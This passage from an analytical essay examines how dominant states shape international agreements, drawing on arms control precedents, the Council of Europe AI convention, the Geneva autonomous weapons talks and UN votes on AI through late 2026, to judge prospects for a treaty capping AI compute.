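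The United States kept some advantages. Its forty percent share was still far larger than any other member's, Europe still depended on American rockets, and the 1971 agreement obliged members who set up separate satellite systems to avoid significant economic harm to Intelsat. The United States was willing to share control partly because satellite telephony was a business and posed no great danger if others ran it.

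Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project modeled on Intelsat, in which the United States would hold 52 percent of the votes. Permanent terms could be delayed until as late as five years after AGI exists. By then, other members might have nothing left to withhold, unless the kill switches the plan would give them still worked.

### How much the precedents can prove

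Historians study these negotiations because they were important or ended badly, so they are not a random sample like Koremenos's. A single case can refute a general claim, but it can't show how common an outcome is. Intelsat refutes the claim that a dominant state never gives up a voting majority, and the Suppliers Group refutes the claim that a formal veto always protects a small state.

The cases also influenced one another, so fewer of them are independent than it appears. The deadline in the Non-Proliferation Treaty helped produce the 1996 test ban, and India's 1974 nuclear test led to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The same few governments negotiated nearly all of the agreements, often through the same officials, and American power over Western Europe during the Cold War affected most of the outcomes.

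AI is easier to hide than most of these technologies. An atmospheric nuclear test spreads debris that other countries can collect, and a satellite is visible in orbit, but outsiders can't see what a data centre is computing. The Biological Weapons Convention may be a closer comparison. It has no inspectors, and Wasil and colleagues recount that the Soviet Union violated it with a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed the programme. The United States later rejected a proposed verification system, partly to protect companies' proprietary information. AI developers would have an even stronger reason to object, because their model weights would be at stake.

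Waiting also helped the weaker parties in these cases, but it might not with AI. Intelsat's members waited seven years for better terms, and the non-nuclear states waited 25 for their chance to bargain over the treaty's extension. If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling each year, then after seven years a developer under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP could train a model as capable as one that had required about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP at the start. A chance for smaller members to renegotiate a compute agreement would therefore have to come within a year or two to be of much use.

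The nuclear negotiators had also seen the kind of harm they were trying to prevent. Finke argues that governments accepted unusually intrusive inspections in the 1960s because they thought nuclear war was a real possibility, and cites a report that Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at at least one in three. A study of the Baruch Plan excerpted in BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* warns that future technologies may not cause such visible harm before governments have to act. Even after the missile crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev took nine months to agree on a treaty, and it still allowed the tests their generals most wanted to continue.

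## The record of AI negotiations to December 2026

Governments have negotiated over AI without the pressure of a crisis like that. They have completed one broad treaty on its use, argued about autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 and voted on AI several times at the United Nations. This record is the most direct evidence of how the United States behaves when other states want rules on AI, because the arms control cases concern other technologies and mostly date from the Cold War.

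### Whether a treaty should cover companies

The Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Only member countries could vote on the text, but the United States, Canada and Japan could speak and submit proposals as observers. Even so, the United States and the European Commission dominated the talks, according to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), which draws on interviews about the negotiations.

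The main dispute between the Commission and the United States was whether the convention should cover companies by default. The Commission wanted to cover them unless a government exempted them, and the United States wanted to leave them out unless a government opted to include them. If a bank used an AI system to decide who gets a loan, the Commission's version would by default give its customers the convention's protections, such as a way to challenge the decision, while the American version would do so only if their government had opted in. Either version would cover a welfare agency and any company that ran the agency's AI system.

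American officials made clear from the start that they could accept binding rules only for public bodies and the companies working on their behalf. Congress was still debating its approach to AI, and President Biden's executive order of October 2023 applied largely to federal agencies. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom sided with the United States. Javadi argues in *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us* that the United States might have left the talks if it had not won this concession, and that this risk pushed the EU to compromise.

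The European Commission had slowed the talks until EU governments gave it instructions in November 2022, so the real bargaining began in spring 2023. The negotiators released drafts in February and July of that year. After the July draft, far fewer company representatives came to the meetings. Hoxtell explains that American companies expected no new regulation from the treaty, while European ones would have to follow the EU's AI Act anyway.

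The final text automatically covers public authorities and companies acting for them. For all other companies, each party must declare whether it will apply the convention's obligations to them or take other measures that serve the same purpose. A party can't ignore these companies but can decide how much to do about them, so neither Hoxtell's term "opt-in" nor Javadi's "opt-out" quite fits. The Commission secured the requirement to make a declaration, and in return the United States could sign without openly exempting its companies from a human rights treaty.

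So a state with no vote got most of what it wanted on the most disputed clause. It is less clear how much the others minded. The Commission and at least eight EU governments, including those of Germany and France, cared more about attracting many parties than about writing an ambitious text. The AI Act already bound companies in the EU, so a weak clause barely reduced Europeans' protection at home. The strongest objections came from civil society groups, which argued that most of the risks to human rights come from private companies.

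The two sides reversed positions on national security. The United States wanted the convention to cover security uses of AI, partly so that countries such as China couldn't join without accepting limits on those uses. EU governments insisted on keeping security out of the AI Act and gave the Commission no authority to include it in the convention. The United States gave way, and the convention exempts national security.

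In both disputes, the winning side could point to a constraint at home. American negotiators couldn't promise to regulate companies without Congress, and the Commission couldn't discuss security without new instructions from 27 governments. A negotiator who plainly lacks the power to concede is hard to pressure. This advantage doesn't depend on owning chips, and the EU used it as effectively as the United States did. However, the American position also carried the threat of leaving, which the EU, as the treaty's main sponsor, could hardly make.

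The two sides agreed to keep companies and civil society groups out of the drafting group. Javadi reports that Washington asked for this. The officials Hoxtell cites defended the exclusion as a way to save time and stop leaks. Civil society groups still won a few additions, such as a duty to assess how AI systems affect human rights and democracy. But government officials resisted their demand for detailed rules on AI research, the stage of development that a treaty capping training runs would have to regulate.

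The United States signed in September 2024, when the convention opened for signature. By September 2025 there were 17 signatories, counting the EU as one. They included Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, which had all wanted the weaker clause. The convention enters into force after five ratifications, three of them by Council of Europe members, so the United States can't delay it by refusing to ratify. Hoxtell's chronology, which runs to the end of 2025, lists no ratifications, only a June 2025 proposal by the European Commission that the EU ratify.

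The United States has signed the convention but not ratified it, and President Trump has rescinded the executive order on which the American position partly rested. The Europeans weakened the clause on companies to bring in the United States, which the convention so far does not bind. After the United States left the Trans-Pacific Partnership, the other parties could suspend the provisions they disliked. The convention's text, by contrast, stays as it is, and a country such as Uruguay, which played no part in the dispute, can use the choice that the United States obtained.

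### From "negotiate" to "elaborate" in Geneva

The convention on AI shows that a strong state can influence a treaty without having a vote. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and a review conference every five years. The talks operate by consensus, so every party has a veto.

At the 2021 conference, most governments wanted to start negotiating new rules. Human Rights Watch, in *Killer Robots* (2021), held Russia, the United States, India and Israel primarily responsible for blocking negotiations. The United States proposed spending two years on a voluntary code of conduct, but few governments supported the proposal. The conference agreed to hold ten days of meetings to "consider proposals and elaborate" possible measures. Two years later, the parties gave an expert group the firmer task of working to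 "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" by the end of 2026 (Stop Killer Robots, 2026).

The expert group's text changed as that deadline approached. In 2025 its members argued over a requirement for "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Supporters of the phrase included Germany, Australia, Brazil and the United Kingdom. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that Israel, Russia and the United States opposed it. Russia called it subjective, and the United States objected that it was a new term that existing law did not require.

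The group adopted its final report by consensus in September 2026. The report still affirms that weapons need human control and judgment to comply with international law, so the three objectors didn't get everything they wanted. But Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists several widely supported provisions that were removed after states including Russia and the United States insisted on changes. The final report no longer refers to the design and development of weapons, which is when engineers decide what a weapon can do. It covers only the law of armed conflict instead of all international law. It also dropped predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, the last of which would let investigators work out why a weapon had fired.

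When the review conference opened on 16 November 2026, Russia blocked the agenda by objecting to letting observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, take part in the debate. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* cites a news agency report that no other state supported the Russian demand, but the consensus rule allowed Russia to block the agenda alone. The parties moved into closed informal meetings for much of the week, which largely gave Russia the result it wanted. On the last day, Egypt's delegates shouted at the conference president in protest at the exclusion of states that aren't parties.

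The bargaining was over whether governments would "negotiate", whether the result would bind them and how long the work would take. The campaigners' position in the table comes from Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots. The terms of the outcome come from Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

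| | Campaigners | United States | Adopted on 21 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Negotiate a protocol | Draft guidelines | "Elaborate" an instrument by consensus |
| Legal force | Binding | Not binding | Left open, with experts to recommend |
| Time | One year | Five years | Two years |

The outcome is between the two positions. Its timing is closer to the campaigners' position, but only if governments need no further negotiation after the two years. If the experts recommend a binding protocol in 2028 and the parties take another year to negotiate it, the rules will be ready in 2029 at the earliest, and any party can still block them then.

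Shortly before the talks ended, a stronger draft proposed to launch negotiations on a "framework protocol", according to an AFP report on Head Topics, *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*. The protocol would mainly have restated existing law on armed conflict and might have added new rules later. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that, according to the conference president, Julien Thoni of Switzerland, some delegations objected to the word "negotiate".

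Most accounts blame Russia for obstructing negotiations. One diplomat told AFP that only one delegation was actively opposing a process focused on negotiations. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of reporting by The Guardian, adds that diplomats said Russia was deliberately obstructing the talks, while the Americans were trying to reach a consensus. But Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that nobody was innocent and suggested that other countries were hiding behind Russia.

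Both accounts can be true. The United States opposed binding rules, so if Russia had dropped its objections, the American delegates would have had to accept the draft protocol or block it themselves. They never had to choose, much like the dominant state in the earlier model, which let a newcomer object. But this doesn't prove that the United States would have used its veto, since a protocol that mostly restated existing law would have required little of it.

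It is also hard to say what the other parties would have chosen, because the number of states in favour depends on the proposal. In October 2026, 163 states voted at the United Nations to call for negotiations. Antena 3 counted more than 100 that asked for new law around the time of the Geneva conference. By September, only 76 had said they supported moving to negotiations in Geneva, and 70 of those were parties with a say in the decision. Those 70 made up 55 percent of the 128 parties, a simple majority but well short of two thirds. Unless support grew a good deal before November, the campaigners could have lost under a two-thirds rule as well as under consensus.

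News reports disagree about where France and Germany stood. IBTimes UK, citing the American broadcaster NPR, lists them among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for negotiating binding rules. Antena 3 lists both among countries that opposed a binding law. In November 2025 both had signed a joint paper on the talks with some 40 other governments (United Nations, 2025). At the conference France was promoting a mixture of binding and non-binding provisions, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. That probably explains why journalists put France on both sides.

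Campaigners have long wanted to move the subject elsewhere, either to an independent treaty process, like those that banned landmines and cluster munitions, or to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) recommends the Assembly as the more inclusive forum. Officials from 96 countries attended the Assembly's first meeting on the subject in May 2025. The test ban treaty also moved from Geneva to the General Assembly in New York in 1996.

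A treaty written there could include everything cut from the Geneva text. It would bind only the states that joined, and the leading makers of autonomous weapons probably wouldn't. The possibility of such a treaty may still matter in Geneva, because a government that blocks everything in the Geneva talks gives the others a reason to leave. That might be one reason the United States, which had asked for five years and no obligations, accepted two years with the question of obligations left open.

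### American votes at the United Nations

The General Assembly can adopt a resolution over any state's objection, but its AI resolutions are not binding. They therefore show what governments prefer but give little evidence of what they would give up.

In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American draft on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI without a vote. More than 120 states co-sponsored the text, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). That July the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries gain access to AI, which 140 countries backed. At that stage each of the two leading powers could write a text that nearly every country accepted.

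The United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* records that in 2024 a committee of the Assembly approved a resolution on military AI by 165 votes to 2, with only Russia and North Korea against. The United States voted for it, but a year later it voted against a similar resolution, together with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. The United States explained its vote by warning of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

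The votes on autonomous weapons followed a similar course. In December 2024, 166 states supported a resolution that set up talks in New York, and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia opposed it. By October 2026, the count on a second resolution was 163 in favour and five against, with the United States and Israel now among the opponents, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. The second resolution went further than the first by calling for negotiations, so some of the new opposition could be a reaction to the text. That explanation works less well for the military AI resolution, which had changed little. The obvious cause there is the change of government in Washington in January 2025.

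These votes come close to the most informative test, in which a strong state leaves an agreement for reasons unrelated to it. When the United States changed sides, the other governments didn't weaken the resolutions to win it back, and hardly any followed it. But they were risking little, because a non-binding resolution, unlike a compute limit, is worth almost as much without the United States as with it.

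In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed by consensus to create two permanent bodies for AI, a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI governance, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. It first met in Geneva in July 2026. If all 193 member states spoke and nobody else did, each would have about five minutes. Governments can use the Dialogue to compare policies, but it is not designed to write rules.

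The United States had not blocked that consensus. When the panel came before the Assembly again in the next session, the American delegate asked for a recorded vote and registered a "strong objection" to it, according to the United Nations. The Assembly approved the text by 117 votes to 2, with two abstentions. The strongest state was almost alone in its opposition and couldn't stop the panel, though it is free to ignore the panel's reports.

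In September 2026 the disagreement reached the Security Council. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports that the American representative rejected global governance of AI and the transfer of responsibility to international organisations. The Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, called for restrictions and close cooperation, and accused unnamed major powers of trying to preserve their lead through monopoly. President Trump told the UN that the United States was far ahead of China and everyone else and intended to stay there.

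China's position suits it as the second-placed country in AI, because international restrictions would constrain the leading country most. China has been more cautious in its votes than in its speeches, and it abstained on the October resolution about autonomous weapons. A French researcher quoted in The Straits Times described its stance as "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

On 24 November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved a Russian resolution supporting the panel and the Dialogue. The reported vote was 79 to 57, with 42 abstentions. 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) names Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors and Brazil, India and China among the supporters. The resolution leaves out military AI, calls for developing countries to have wider access to AI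 technology and opposes its monopolisation by a few states and companies. The full Assembly was due to consider the resolution in December.

The count comes from Russian diplomats, as reported by Russian news agencies, and Russia wrote the resolution. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) gives 47 abstentions instead of 42. Either figure is possible with 193 member states, and only the UN's own voting record could show which is right. The margin is 22 votes in both versions.

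Mills calls the vote the deepest split over AI that the UN has recorded, but it is a misleading measure of support for UN governance of AI. The European Union had welcomed the panel and the Dialogue in August 2025, yet Russian officials say the opponents of the resolution supporting them were Western countries. According to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, the sharpest disagreement was over sharing technology and helping poorer countries to develop. Some governments may also have opposed the resolution because Russia sponsored it. A European government could want a UN inspectorate for AI and still refuse to support a Russian text about monopolies.

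### Small groups and what they promise

The American government has been more willing to cooperate in groups where it can choose the members and subjects. Its dialogue with China includes a channel for AI incidents, but the dialogue has produced no announced commitment to test models or limit compute. Trump and Xi's unwritten understanding on human control of military decisions has no means of verification, and neither leader has defined "control".

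That understanding affected the Geneva conference, held the same week. American officials there pointed out that Trump and Xi had discussed human control, according to Antena 3, but remained reluctant to accept a binding treaty. In 2025 the United States had opposed a phrase about human control whose meaning 127 other parties would have helped decide. It was more comfortable discussing the idea privately with one country, which left it free to make its own interpretation.

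The United States also set the agenda of Pax Silica. The group's declaration aims to secure supply chains, so it concerns who can obtain computing power and does not limit how much each member uses. The Netherlands and Japan, whose companies could help enforce a compute limit, already coordinate with Washington through the group, though not for that purpose. They could use the same arrangements to track chips for a treaty, but only if the United States wanted one.

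Government bodies that test AI models have their own network. The United States hosted its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, with nine other members, including the European Union, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom. The members run joint tests to compare their methods. Membership doesn't oblige any government to test a model or to stop its release, and China isn't a member.

States outside the two leading powers have been more ambitious. In September 2026, Finland and Norway led an appeal at the United Nations for compulsory testing of the most advanced AI systems before release. The appeal also raised the possibility of an oversight body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Mills counts 22 countries behind it, though others count 21. His article is not wholly reliable, since it also wrongly claims that the United States never signed the Council of Europe convention.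 The United States, China and the United Kingdom didn't sign the appeal.

| Forum | United States | China | Content on testing or compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Signed, not ratified | Not involved | Impact assessments, no compute limit |
| US-China dialogue | Member | Member | No commitment announced |
| Pax Silica | Leader | Not a member | Chip supply, no compute limit |
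| Network of testing bodies | Founder | Not a member | Voluntary joint tests |
| Paris call of November 2026 | Not signed | Not signed | Voluntary access for some independent testers |
| September 2026 appeal | Not signed | Not signed | Compulsory tests before release |

Only one text in this table contains a call for compulsory tests, and neither leading power backs it. The governments that signed it give up very little, because few of them have companies that would have to submit a model.

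Many countries have no part in even these efforts. Mills cites a UN advisory body's finding that 118 of the 193 member states were not represented in seven prominent AI governance initiatives. Most of these states are in Africa, Asia and Latin America. China has aimed its training programmes, open-source models and proposed cooperation organisation at their governments. If they came to depend on Chinese models and training, Beijing could gain influence over their votes, just as American protection gives Washington influence over its allies.

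### Did strong states dilute these texts, or did the texts need diluting?

One reading of this record is that the United States and Russia used their power to weaken rules that most governments wanted. Another is that the drafters had to weaken the rules because a text without these states would have achieved nothing. These readings overlap more than their supporters tend to admit, because a strong state weakens a text by convincing the others that it will otherwise stay out. Every such concession can therefore be seen as either pressure or prudence.

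If negotiators weaken a treaty to include a state, that state should then accept the weaker text. The United States signed the Council of Europe's convention but so far is not bound by it, though the negotiators could not have known in March 2024 who would win the American election that November. The weaker clause also brought in Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, and if these three ratify, the Europeans will have gained something from their concession.

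In Geneva, concessions have not secured agreement to the next step. Under a consensus rule, a government can obtain a concession at each stage without committing itself to anything at the next. The parties accepted a vague mandate in 2021 and a firmer one in 2023. In September 2026 they let Russia and the United States remove widely supported provisions from the experts' report, which Human Rights Watch still considered a sufficient basis for negotiations. When the conference had to decide two months later whether to negotiate on that basis, Russia refused and the United States asked for five years of work on guidelines.

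Defenders of the second reading can reasonably reply that, after twelve years of failure, the Geneva talks at least have a mandate to produce an instrument. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, stressed that a binding one remains possible. The alternative would be a treaty without the states that make the weapons. In 2024, Javadi thought it plausible that governments at the UN would adopt an ambitious AI treaty and that the United States, China and many European states would then decline to join it, as the nuclear powers have declined to join the treaty banning nuclear weapons. He would still prefer a strong treaty with few parties, which others could be drawn into later.

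That preference makes sense for a human rights treaty, where each country's citizens benefit from their own government's restraint. It makes less sense for a compute limit, because a training run in the United States could endanger everyone, regardless of what Norway has signed. The second reading is therefore more persuasive for a compute limit, but for the same reason the United States could demand far larger concessions than it did in Strasbourg.

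Neither reading accounts for the part other governments played in weakening the agreements. EU members took national security out of the Council of Europe convention against American wishes, and governments on both sides resisted rules on research. In Geneva the most obstructive state was Russia, which is far behind the leaders in AI. It succeeded because the procedure gave it a veto and because it was willing to antagonize everyone else. If a compute treaty gave every party a veto, a state like Russia might obstruct it as much as the state with the most chips.

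The convention could soon provide better evidence about American influence. If it enters into force without the United States, each remaining party will still have to declare how it plans to treat private companies. If Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom choose the full obligations, that would suggest they supported the weaker clause mainly to keep the United States in, whereas if they choose the lighter alternative, they probably wanted it for themselves.
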